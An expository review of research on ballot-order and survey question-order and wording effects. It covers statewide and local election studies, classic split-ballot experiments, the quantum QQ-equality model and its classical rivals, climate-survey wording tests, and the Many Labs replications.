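Being listed first gave Democrats and Republicans no detectable advantage in general elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party. In primaries, where all the candidates share a party and the label can't help voters choose between them, it gave them about 2 points. Ho and Imai calculated that a different order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primaries. Nonpartisan candidates gained about 2 points even in general elections, but the only nonpartisan office in the data was the state's head of education, so either the missing label or the obscurity of the office could explain that result.

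Other researchers had reported much larger effects for famous candidates. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy found that George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California was over 9 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai showed that the share of voters registered as Republicans followed almost the same pattern across the seven positions, which ballot order could not have caused because people had registered before the election. With seven candidates and 80 districts, Bush was first in only about 11 districts, and these happened to be more Republican than the ones where he was last. Comparing first place with all the other places cut the estimate to about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

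The state held only one random draw. A single draw can by luck put a candidate first in districts that already favor them, and treating the 80 districts as if each had held its own draw makes the result look far more certain than it is. Ho and Imai avoided this problem by averaging over many candidates, races and elections.

Local elections offer many more races. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 of them in California between 1995 and 2021, none with party labels. Candidates listed first got 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where the average share is larger. In a race with two candidates, half are listed first and the average share is 50%, while in a race with ten, a tenth are listed first and the average share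 is 10%.

After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. It raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points, because a small gain can decide a close race. The effect was largest for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member. For mayors it was smaller and not statistically significant. This pattern matches the statewide results. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), a statistician's comment on another study with unusually large estimates, also describes larger effects in minor races as plausible. Nonwhite candidates gained more from being listed first than white candidates did (1.9 points compared with 1.2).

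The effect also seemed larger when the local election shared a ballot with a presidential one (1.5 points) than when held separately (1.1 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. Freeder and colleagues had expected a larger effect with a shared ballot because a presidential election brings out people who know little about local candidates and gives them a longer ballot.

*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka 2023) found no general advantage for candidates listed first or last in ranked-choice voting, in which people number the candidates in order of preference. The paper tested this because ranking demands more of voters, so the order of names could matter more. Its survey experiments took place during the 2022 elections for mayor of Oakland and for Alaska's seats in the US House and Senate. Respondents ranked the real candidates on an imitation ballot, with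 the names in a random order for each respondent. In Oakland, being listed first clearly affected the average rank of only one of the ten candidates.

The samples were too small to rule out effects of the size found in California. Only 169 people in Oakland passed the attention checks, so each candidate was listed first for about 17 of them. A gain of 2 points would be undetectable in a group that small.

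The Alaskan respondents saw four names in random order, so each of the 24 ways to number the lines from top to bottom should have been equally common if people were reporting their real preferences. But the sequence 3, 2, 4, 1 appeared significantly more often than 1, 2, 3, 4. Atsusaka suggests that people without a full set of preferences fill in a pattern, but avoid one that would look careless. The uneven pattern appeared among attentive respondents, whereas the rankings of inattentive ones looked random. If real voters do the same, order affects the result without favouring the top or the bottom of the ballot. Nobody has yet shown that they do, and 190 Alaskan respondents are a small sample on which to base the theory.

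The largest effects in this group of studies come from voters who use order as a clue to party. In 13 statewide judicial races in North Carolina between 2004 and 2016, each between one Democrat and one Republican, the ballot showed no party labels. The presidential race on the same ballot had them. A voter who wanted to support one party throughout might assume that its candidates were always listed in the same position. That assumption was wrong in six of the 13 races, and chance had largely determined which six. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues compared these six with the other seven in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (2025) and estimated that the reversed order led 12.0% of Democratic partisans and 15.4% of Republican partisans to vote for the wrong candidate.

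One of the six was a 2016 race for the state's Supreme Court. The ballot listed Donald Trump above Hillary Clinton, but the Democratic judge above the Republican one. Trump won 76 of the state's 100 counties, and the Republican judge won only 24 of those 76. On the same ballot, five Republican candidates for a lower court did have party labels, and each won at least 87% of Trump's counties. In the 17 races with labels that Arlotto and colleagues examined, a reversed order had no such effect, which supports their explanation. But thirteen races is a small sample, and the estimates have standard errors of about 4 points.

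The misled voters were looking for a particular party and reasonably inferred its candidate's position from the order in the race above, so this is neither primacy nor recency. Their mistakes largely cancel out. If partisans were evenly divided between the parties and made mistakes at the estimated rates, nearly 14% of them would vote for the wrong candidate, but the Democrat's share would rise by only 1.7 points.

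## The order of the questions

The North Carolina voters took their cue from the race printed just above the one they were voting on. Survey respondents do something similar when one question follows a related one. The earlier question can suggest that two cases deserve equal treatment, or bring to mind a fact or standard of comparison that people would not otherwise have used. People may also feel that they have already answered part of the next question, and so answer only the rest. The two answers may move closer together or further apart, depending on which of these happens.

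### Equal treatment

The best-known example dates from 1948, when Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters who would send news back to their own countries. Only 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018, *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*). People who have just claimed a right for American reporters find it hard to refuse the same right to communist reporters.

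Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got a considerably smaller shift, perhaps partly because 55% of Americans would by then admit the Russians without prompting. In a 1983 repeat, that figure was 44%. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock found a shift of 25.5 points. The three earlier experiments averaged about 30 points, and the difference could easily be chance. The new respondents came from Lucid, the platform where people answered carelessly in the acquiescence studies. Carelessness should weaken an effect that depends on remembering the previous question, so the shift among attentive people may be larger.

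A 1947 Gallup poll asked whether businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates, and whether labor unions should. When the business question came first, 13% supported spending by businesses and 16% supported spending by unions. When the union question came first, 23% supported spending by unions and 24% supported spending by businesses. In both orders, support on the second question moved most or all of the way to the level of support on the first.

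Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 in a project that surveyed probability samples totalling 25,640 people in 12 countries. They reasoned that a norm of equal treatment can change the totals only where people already favour one side. The table shows the countries where people did favour one side.

| Country | Businesses, asked first | Change when second (points) | Unions, asked first | Change when second (points) |
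|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.0% | +5.1 | 43.4% | −5.6 |
| Canada | 17.5% | +5.9 | 24.1% | −5.4 |
| Netherlands | 9.0% | +4.2 | 13.6% | +1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 19.8% | +5.2 | 27.8% | −2.0 |
| Denmark | 46.1% | +1.7 | 33.0% | +5.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.7% | −1.4 | 9.8% | +5.2 |
| Iceland | 8.6% | +4.3 | 4.3% | −0.1 |

In every country except Iceland, the less popular side gained 4 to 6 points when the question about it was asked second. The more popular side lost significant support only in the United States and Canada, so people seem more willing to extend a right than to withdraw one. Iceland does not fit the theory, because the more popular side gained support there while support for the less popular side did not change.

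In Germany, Norway and Sweden, support for the two sides did not differ significantly, and question order had no significant effect. These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. Norwegians favoured unions by 4.4 points, and both answers moved 2 or 3 points in the predicted direction. With about 1,170 respondents, the Norwegian survey was too small to distinguish a small effect from none.

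A wish to be consistent would produce the same pattern as a norm of fairness. If some people just repeat their first answer, support for the second side moves towards support for the first, or stays the same if the two were already equal.

However, people do not make their answers consistent on every pair of related questions. In two of their surveys, Peyton and colleagues asked the same people about spending on welfare and on aid to the poor, in random order. The gap between the answers was about as large as when separate groups answered, so people did not bring their answers into line. They cite evidence from Huber and Paris (2013) that Americans think the two names describe different programmes. Consistency seems to matter when people see two cases as alike. For example, *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses* mentions that people's views on expelling students for plagiarism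 depend on whether they have just considered firing a professor for it.

The effect might be smaller among educated people, because they may be more likely to think of the other side without prompting. A 1996 meta-analysis by Narayan and Krosnick found this pattern across four experiments on equal treatment. Stark and colleagues did not find it, since only two of their 44 tests of education on the union and business questions were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

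### The abortion questions

Question order can also widen the gap between the answers to two questions. In 1979 Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion in cases where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% did. Answers to the defect question hardly changed, with 84.0% saying yes when it came first and 83.0% when it came second.

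One explanation is subtraction. People do not normally ask the same thing twice in conversation, so respondents who have already answered about birth defects may take the next question to be about women who want an abortion for other reasons. The other explanation is contrast. Just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one, not wanting more children may seem a weak reason after a serious defect.

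Bishop and colleagues had cast doubt on subtraction in 1985, when they asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman and nobody mentioned birth defects. Subtraction also takes some mental effort, so it should be more common among educated people, but neither the early experiments nor the newer ones found that.

Both explanations require people to see a birth defect as a better reason for an abortion than not wanting more children. Stark and colleagues tested this in 14 samples. In 11 of them, more people accepted the birth defect as a reason when each question was asked first. The order effect appeared in ten of these 11, lowering support for allowing the married woman an abortion by 5.5 to 20.8 points, although the smallest drop was only marginally significant. The exception was Japan, where acceptance of the two reasons differed most. The Japanese translation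 asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of whether it should be legal, and Japan was the only country to rely entirely on face-to-face interviews. Either difference might explain the exception.

The three Scandinavian samples count against the usual explanation, in which contrast or subtraction depends on a gap in support between the two reasons. When each reason came first, 91.5% accepted the married woman's reason and 91.4% accepted the defect in Denmark, 85.9% accepted each in Norway, and 93.4% and 95.3% did in Sweden. Although there was no clear gap, asking about the defect first lowered support for the married woman by 9.9 points in Denmark, 10.7 in Norway and 3.4 in Sweden. Across all the samples, the size of the gap was also practically unrelated to the size of the shift.

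Stark and colleagues suggest how the contrast explanation could still hold. A person who can only call stones "light" or "heavy" may call two stones heavy even though one weighs far more. Scandinavians may likewise have said yes to both reasons while finding one much stronger, and a scale with more steps could reveal the difference. Alternatively, the defect question may change how people understand the question about the married woman. Asked on its own, that question may seem to be about a woman's right to choose, but after a question about a medical reason, it may seem to be about whether her reason is good enough. This explanation would hold even where nearly everyone supports legal abortion, but the experiment cannot test it.

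Order mattered much less for comparisons between countries. For each of the four questions, Stark and colleagues correlated the national percentages when the question was asked first with those when it was asked second. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, so a researcher who used the same order in every country would rank the countries similarly with either order.

### A part and the whole

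Some surveys ask about one part of life and then about life as a whole. In 1991 Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life in general. The answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. They argued that answering the relationship question first brought the relationship to mind, so people gave it more weight when judging their lives. The answers move together here in the sense that each person's two answers become more alike, whether or not the averages change, which is different from the earlier sense.

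*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological experiments in many countries, put the same questions to a much larger sample of 7,460 people and did not reproduce the result. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original finding. Nothing came before the two questions in the original study, so earlier tasks in the replication session might have interfered. But among the 470 people who answered these questions before any other task, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

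The original study had only 50 people in each group, so it could not measure the effect precisely. Its 95% interval ran from almost no difference between the correlations to a difference nearly twice the study's estimate. The replication's interval lay entirely below that range.

Subtraction might still play a part. If some people leave their relationship out of the general answer because they think they have already covered it, the correlation among them falls, which could cancel a rise among others. But nothing in the new data shows that this happened, and an explanation that allows the correlation to rise, fall or stay the same is hard to test. The simplest reading is that a single question about a relationship does not noticeably change how most people judge their lives, probably because relationships matter enough that people think of them anyway.

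### Four patterns

In a 2002 review of Gallup polls, David Moore distinguished four patterns of order effects by comparing the results for each question when it was asked first and when it was asked second. The figures in the table come from *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) and exclude people who gave no opinion.

| Questions and year | First subject | Second subject | Pattern |
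|---|---|---|---|
| Are Bill Clinton and Al Gore honest? (1997) | 53.5% → 58.8% | 76.2% → 66.7% | Closer together |
| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? (1995) | 47.6% → 40.9% | 68.7% → 71.4% | Further apart |
| Do many whites dislike blacks, and many blacks dislike whites? (1996) | 41.6% → 53.9% | 46.1% → 56.0% | Both up |
| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? (1999) | 66.2% → 53.9% | 48.3% → 35.6% | Both down |

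In each cell, the first figure is the share saying yes when the question came first, and the second is the share when it came second.

Answers to questions about affirmative action show the first pattern too. The Journalist's Resource reports that Americans were less likely to support programmes for women after being asked about programmes for racial minorities, and more likely to support programmes for minorities after being asked about programmes for women. Both effects narrowed the gap in support between the two.

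The patterns are hard to predict. Moore thought that people judged Clinton and Gore alike because they saw the two men as similar, but Gingrich and Dole were both leading Republicans and their ratings moved apart. The evidence for that split is also weak. With about 400 people in each half of the sample, Gingrich's fall of nearly 7 points is of borderline significance, and Dole's rise of under 3 could easily be chance. The shifts in the other two polls are well beyond what chance would likely produce. However, each baseball question opened with a reminder of the player's offence, which was betting on games for Rose and taking money to lose the World Series for Jackson. People asked about a player second had therefore heard about two scandals instead of one, so the shift is not due to order alone.

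### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Clinton and Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. Among all respondents, including those with no opinion, 50% said yes for Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second. Clinton's 7-point rise and Gore's 8-point drop are each only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 6 points.

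Those two gaps compare different halves of the sample. In the half asked about Clinton first, Gore led by 10 points (60% to 50%), and in the half asked about Gore first, he led by 11 (68% to 57%). A pollster using either order alone would have found almost the same gap, but would have overstated or understated how much people trusted both men.

The reason is visible in how people combined their answers. This table again leaves out those with no opinion.

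| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |

Starting with Gore, the more trusted man, raised the share of respondents saying yes to both questions by about 7 percentage points and lowered the share saying no to both by almost the same amount. The share giving two different answers barely changed, at 22.1% with Clinton first and 22.5% with Gore first.

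Wang and Busemeyer call this regularity the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For two yes-or-no questions A and B, it states that the chance of giving two different answers is the same in both orders:

P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

Ordinary probability does not require this. The two sides describe different groups of people, and question order could change how many of them give different answers.

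The equality also holds in the 1996 poll on racial hostility, where the shifts look quite different. The shares giving two yeses or two noes changed little. Among people whose answers differed, most said yes to whichever question came second. When the question about whites came first, 16.1% said no and then yes to the one about blacks, while 1.7% said yes and then no. When the question about blacks came first, 13.8% said no and then yes to the one about whites, while 6.0% said yes and then no. The total share whose two answers differed was similar in both orders, at 17.9% and 19.8%.

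### The quantum model and its tests

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics, and then tested it. Wang told Inside Science that they are not suggesting the brain is a quantum computer. In the model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer has its own direction, or set of directions, in the same space. Answering a question projects the arrow onto the direction or directions for the answer given, and the squared length of the projection is the probability of giving that answer. The projected arrow is then stretched back to length 1 and becomes the person's state of mind for the next question.

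In their simplest illustration, the directions for "yes, Clinton is honest" and "yes, Gore is honest" are 45 degrees apart, and the person's arrow lies between them, closer to Gore's. The probability of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. Either answer about one man moves the arrow to exactly 45 degrees from both answers about the other, so the probability of a yes falls to 0.50 for whoever comes second. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the act of answering one question can change the answer to the next.

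The equality follows from simple algebra. Let P project the arrow onto "yes" for the first question, and let Q do the same for the second. The probability that the two answers differ depends only on the expression P + Q − PQ − QP. Swapping P and Q leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders. The result needs no adjustable numbers, which is unusual for a theory in psychology.

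Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 72 datasets, mostly national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people. These included 66 Pew surveys not chosen for showing order effects. Across those 66, the order effects were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0004), but the departures from the equality were not (p = 0.46). Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, reprint a plot from that work in which a rise in one kind of matching answer generally goes with a similar fall in the other (a correlation of −0.82 across the 72 datasets).

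This is good evidence for the equality, but the 72 tests were not equally demanding. The difference in disagreement between the two orders cannot exceed the order effect, so if order hardly matters, the equality must hold approximately. Only 17 of the datasets had an order effect above 10 points. Small samples can also hide a failure. When Wang and Busemeyer repeated the racial hostility questions with 224 people in a laboratory, 35% answered the two questions differently in one order and 28% in the other, but the sample was too small to show whether a gap of 7 or 8 points is real.

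The equality fails for the baseball questions, where 34% gave different answers to the two questions with Rose first and 19% with Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer say this is because the model applies only if nothing but the previous answer changes between the orders, and here the reminders changed too. Inside Science reports another exception that the theory predicts, a survey that asked a third question between the two.

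### Why the equality does not prove the model

Wang and Busemeyer argued that models based on ordinary probability do not generally satisfy the equality, but some do. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that it holds for a simple model in which people repeat their first answer with a fixed probability r and otherwise answer the second question independently, as if it had come first.

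If a is the share who say yes to Clinton in first place and b the share who say yes to Gore, the model predicts:

- Clinton in second place: a + r(b − a)
- Gore in second place: b − r(b − a)
- Two different answers, in either order: (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The last line stays the same when a and b are swapped, so the equality holds exactly. With a = 0.50, b = 0.68 and r = 0.4, Clinton rises to 57% and Gore falls to 61%, close to the poll's 57% and 60%. However, the predicted share of different answers is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, well above the actual 0.22. Leaving out people with no opinion does not solve the problem. Clinton's shift then implies an r of about 0.23 and Gore's about 0.42, and the predicted share of different answers is between 0.28 and 0.37.

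The model predicts too much disagreement because it assumes that views of the two men are unrelated apart from the repetition, but many Democrats trusted both and many Republicans trusted neither. Kang also proves that the equality holds for a whole population if it holds for every group in it and each group makes up the same share of both halves of the sample. A random split ensures equal shares on average.

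Suppose that 30% of people always trust both men and 10% never trust either. Among the other 60%, let 40% say yes to Clinton and 75% say yes to Gore when each comes first, and let r be one third. Overall, Clinton then gets 54% yes answers when he comes first and 61% when he comes second, while Gore gets 75% first and 68% second. In either order, 22% of people say yes to one man and no to the other. All eight percentages in the table of combined answers are within 2 points of the poll's. A fit this close is easy to get, since the example has five adjustable numbers and the table has only six independent ones. But it shows that the Clinton and Gore results can be explained without anything quantum.

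Repetition cannot be the general explanation of order effects, though. It only pulls the second answer towards the first, so it cannot make both answers rise, as they did in the racial hostility poll. If it were the general explanation, shifts would also be larger where the two questions get more different answers when each is asked first. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this across their datasets and found a correlation of only 0.04. Wang and colleagues had acknowledged that one can build a classical model that satisfies the equality, and asked for a general theory that both satisfies it and explains the order effects.

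Costello and Watts propose a model in which people estimate probabilities by the ordinary rules but with random error, and an earlier question primes the answer to a later one. They argue that it explains the QQ equality and two other regularities in people's probability estimates that the quantum model cannot explain. Other response habits would also satisfy the equality if they added the same amount of disagreement between the two answers in both orders. For example, a fixed share of people might say no to whichever question comes first and yes to the other. The equality therefore rules out explanations in which one order produces more disagreement than the other, but it is consistent with many others.

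The simplest quantum models also fit the same polls poorly. When each answer has just one direction, the chance of saying yes to Gore after yes to Clinton must equal the chance of saying yes to Clinton after yes to Gore, because both depend only on the angle between the two directions. In the Gallup poll, about 92% said yes to Gore after yes to Clinton, but only about 74% said yes to Clinton after yes to Gore. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) derived a set of these conditions and found that most of the existing data violate them. A quantum model can avoid the conditions by giving each answer several directions, as Wang and Busemeyer's general version does, but that makes it more flexible and harder to test.

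Researchers also disagree about what happens when a survey repeats its first question. In the standard quantum model, answering a second question makes the answer to the first uncertain again. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, point out that this model therefore cannot account for both order effects and people reliably repeating their original answer. They use a broader kind of quantum model that can. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people a question, then a related one, then the first again, on 12 sets of issues, and concluded that the results supported the standard model. Some of the broader models can violate the QQ equality, as Kang notes, so a survey that violated it would rule out only the standard model.

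## How often an edit changes answers, and which edits do so predictably

The best-known wording experiments are famous because they produced large shifts. Experiments in which both versions get the same answers are harder to publish and easier to forget, so the famous ones cannot show how often an edit matters. This is called publication bias, or the file-drawer problem, after where researchers leave unpublished results. *Public opinion on climate change in the USA* (Chen, MacInnis and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of p-values in three leading science journals in 2017, 94% of which were statistically significant.

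Publication bias also exaggerates effects. Suppose an edit shifts answers by 3 points, and many researchers test it with 500 people per version. Only about one experiment in six will show a significant shift in the right direction, and the average shift in those experiments will be about 8 points. If journals publish only those experiments, readers will think the edit's effect is almost three times as large as it is.

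To estimate how often edits change answers, researchers need a set of experiments that were all reported, whatever their results. The 548 Gallup experiments on the order of two answer options read aloud are one such set, and 21% of them showed a significant shift in one direction or the other.

### 110 experiments on climate questions

Chen and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments in five telephone surveys of 4,414 American adults between 2012 and 2018. Four of the surveys were national and one was in Arizona. The surveys were meant to measure opinion on climate change, and the researchers varied the questions at random so that no single wording or order would bias the results. They reported all 110 experiments, some of which ran in more than one survey, for a total of 144 tests.

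The last column of the table shows how many results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Where it gives a range, the count depends on the correction method.

| Kind of edit | Tests | Significant | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 27 | 6 (22%) | 4–5 |
| Order of the questions | 75 | 16 (21%) | 2–3 |
| Seemingly trivial wording | 27 | 6 (22%) | 2–3 |
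| More substantial wording | 15 | 3 (20%) | 2 |
| All | 144 | 31 (22%) | 10–13 (7–9%) |

If no edit had any effect, about seven of the 144 tests would still be significant by chance. The strictest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a result counts only if its p-value is below about 0.0003. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also excludes many real shifts. The share of edits that had some effect is therefore probably higher than the 7 to 9% of results that are convincing on their own.

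A rough calculation suggests how much higher. Let π be the share of edits with a real effect and w the chance that an experiment detects one. The expected share of significant results is then πw + 0.05(1 − π). If this equals the observed share, 0.215, then π is 17% if the experiments detected every real shift and 37% if they detected half. Chen and colleagues report that only about half of their experiments had an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a small effect, which is a shift of 10 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The experiments must therefore have missed many shifts of 5 points, so the higher figure may be nearer the truth. Neither figure is precise, because the same people answered many of the questions and the tests were not independent.

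The figure is similar to Gallup's 21% partly because both sets mostly used samples of several hundred to a few thousand people. Much larger samples would make more shifts statistically significant, but many of those additional shifts would be too small to matter to a pollster.

### Results by type of edit

Six of the climate experiments reversed the order of two answers. In all six, respondents chose an answer more often when it was read last, as they usually do in telephone surveys, and in two the shift was significant, at 13 and 15 points. Ten other experiments had three answers and swapped the two that took a side, such as "more stable" and "more unstable", with "about the same" as the neutral option. In all ten, respondents chose a side more often when it was mentioned first, though only one shift was significant, at 8 points. Chen and colleagues had not expected this. If the neutral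 answer stayed at the end, the pause after the last option never followed either side. That may be why the usual advantage of being read last disappeared, but it would not explain why the side mentioned first gained.

Question order significantly changed answers in 14 of 58 experiments, by an average of 6 points. The effects were concentrated in a few groups of questions. In the national surveys, order mattered for 8 of 12 questions about efficiency standards but only 1 of 11 about energy taxes. In Arizona, it mattered for none of the three questions about efficiency standards, so the national results would have been a poor basis for predicting Arizona's.

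Most of the seemingly trivial wording changes had no detectable effect. These included saying that temperatures had been going up "slowly", changing action "on" global warming to action "to reduce" it, and replacing "is causing" with "has caused". But the tests of verb tense had only about 400 people each, so they could easily have missed a shift of 5 points or more.

The exception was a change to the labels on a rating scale. Some people could answer that businesses were doing "a great deal", "a lot", "a moderate amount", "a little" or "nothing" about global warming. For others, "quite a bit" replaced "a lot" and "some" replaced "a moderate amount". The share choosing "a little" was 14 points higher with the first set of labels, although both sets included that label. The shifts for the matching questions about government and ordinary people were 14 and 9 points, though not necessarily in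 that order. "Some" can describe quite a small amount, so people who would otherwise have said "a little" may have chosen it instead. The labels made no significant difference when people were asked how much each group *should* do.

Changing "would" to "could" had no significant effect in any of five tests. The word appeared in a warning that each of a series of policies "would increase the amount of money that you pay for things you buy". The change might have been expected to raise support, because a policy that could raise prices sounds less costly than one that would.

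These five results are weaker evidence than they seem. The sentence introduced a series of policies, so the five tests appear to be five questions put to the same 1,006 people after a single word change. More importantly, nine other tests found no significant difference between including the whole sentence and leaving it out. If a warning about higher prices does not affect support, there is little reason to expect that softening it would. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of "would" versus "could" in a sentence that people do take into account.

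### "Economists say"

The largest effect in the set came from a question about cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. After explaining the system, interviewers asked some people whether they favoured or opposed a cap and trade system to cut companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They told others that economists say the system "is likely to cause companies to figure out the cheapest way" to reduce emissions, then asked their opinion of "this cap and trade system".

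| Answer | Purpose stated in the question | "Economists say" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36% | 13% |
| Somewhat favour | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 20% |
| Strongly oppose | 22% | 30% |

Support fell 13 points, from 62% to 49%, and strong support fell 23 points when a second version of the question added an apparent endorsement by experts. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the added sentence. But the first version also presented reducing greenhouse gases as the policy's purpose, while the second mentioned the reduction only in a prediction about what companies were likely to do.

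The fall therefore has several possible explanations. People may distrust economists, or "cheapest" may have suggested companies cutting corners. They may also have liked the policy less when its aim was less prominent. An experiment that included or omitted the purpose and the sentence about economists in all four combinations could separate their effects. The result is good evidence that rewriting a question about an unfamiliar policy can change answers a lot, but poor evidence about appeals to economists.

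Another addition had the effect most people would predict. Telling respondents that the government would return the revenue from a green tax to all Americans raised support in all five experiments, by 1 to 17 points, and the increase was significant in two. But this is hardly an edit to the wording, because adding a refund changes the policy itself.

### Other edits to climate questions

In a 2019 study of 7,019 people, Motta and colleagues varied how they asked about climate change. According to Chen and colleagues' description of the study, more people gave affirmative answers when asked to agree or disagree, more abstained when offered "don't know", and more acknowledged that the climate is changing when added text explained how greenhouse gases cause climate change. Motta and colleagues concluded that seemingly trivial decisions about how to ask the question can sometimes significantly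 alter how many Americans appear to believe in human-caused climate change.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different edits. They also used different samples, and Motta's respondents were not a random sample of the public, but the choice of edits is the most likely reason for the contrast. Two of Motta's three edits are among those with the most predictable effects on any topic, and the third gave people a reason for one of the answers. Chen and colleagues mostly tested reordering and small changes of phrase. There is no single rate at which edits change answers, since a researcher could get a figure well above or below 22% by choosing different edits, and perhaps also by choosing an issue that Americans had argued about less.

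### Many Labs 1

Complete reporting can also show whether a famous effect is real. Many Labs 1, the predecessor of Many Labs 2, repeated tests of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*). Most participants were students, and their average age was 26 (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Data from investigating variation in replicability*). They did the tasks on a computer, with nearly all the tasks in random order. Reviewers accepted the protocol before data collection began, and the project published the results from every sample, as *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, notes.

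Three of the 13 effects came from classic survey experiments. The project reported their size as Cohen's d, which puts results from different kinds of question on one scale. For a yes-or-no question, d can be converted back into percentage points. The correlation φ is √(χ²/N), where χ² is the test statistic and N is the number of people. If respondents are split into two equal halves, the shift is φ × 2√(p(1−p)), where p is the average share giving the answer in the two halves. For a given φ, the shift is largest when p is 50%.

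| Experiment | d (99% interval) | Largest shift this allows (points) | Samples with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 1.96 (1.88–2.04) | 70 | 35 of 36 |
| Low or high range for hours of television | 0.49 (0.40–0.58) | 24 | 24 of 36 |
| Admitting foreign reporters, asked first or second | 0.30 (0.23–0.37) | 15 | 13 of 36 |

Counting significant results, as in the last column, is a bad way to judge whether an effect is general. The effect on foreign reporters was significant in only a third of places, but the median sample had 103 people, and an experiment of that size would detect a 15-point shift only about a third of the time. For both the reporters question and the television scale, statistical tests showed no more variation between samples than chance would produce.

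The television result matches the original 1985 experiment almost exactly (d = 0.50). Klein and colleagues list an original effect of only 0.16 for the reporters question, which makes the new effect look nearly twice as large. But the rise from 37% to 73% in the 1948 experiment corresponds to a d of almost 0.8, and by that measure the new effect is less than half the size of the original. The project asked Americans about North Korea instead of Russia, and researchers in other countries chose which country to ask about, so the weaker result could be due to the new question as much as the new respondents.

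The forbid/allow result needs more caution. A χ² of 3,088.7 with 6,292 people gives a φ of 0.70. If each wording went to half the sample, that requires a gap of 66 to 70 points between them, whatever the average share across the two wordings, compared with Rugg's gap of 16 points. Klein and colleagues conclude that the original study underestimated the effect.

That conclusion depends on which answers the project compared. The proper comparison is between "no, don't allow" and "yes, forbid", where a gap of 66 points or more would mean that about two thirds of people said no to both questions. If the project instead compared "yes" with "yes", a large gap could appear without any wording effect. Suppose 85% of participants would permit the speeches, and everyone answers consistently. Then 85% say yes to allowing them and 15% say yes to forbidding them, a gap of 70 points. That level of support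 for free speech is quite plausible among young and mostly American participants.

The article reports only the test statistic and effect size for this experiment, and without the percentages we can't tell which of the two comparisons they describe. The effect varied across samples, including between American and foreign ones, but that is consistent with either comparison. Until the percentages show which one it was, d = 1.96 should not be counted as a larger replication of Rugg's result. The many other replications are better evidence of the asymmetry, and they usually find far smaller shifts.

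The 0.65 that Klein and colleagues list for Rugg is also on a different scale from the new result. It equals the log odds ratio of 62% to 46%. Converted the same way as the new result, Rugg's shift would be a d of about 0.33.

### One question or many

Klein and colleagues found that effect sizes varied far more from one effect to another than from one place to another. That is encouraging for reusing known results, but most of their samples came from universities, and Silber's experiments with the word "freedom" suggest that national differences can matter for some words.

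Repeating one question in 36 places also does not show that the effect extends to other questions. Monin and Oppenheimer raise this objection in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, although the project had replicated one of their own effects. They had tested that effect, which concerns how people reason about chance, in 16 different situations. It was strong in some and absent in others, but clear overall. They found this more convincing than any number of repetitions of a single situation.

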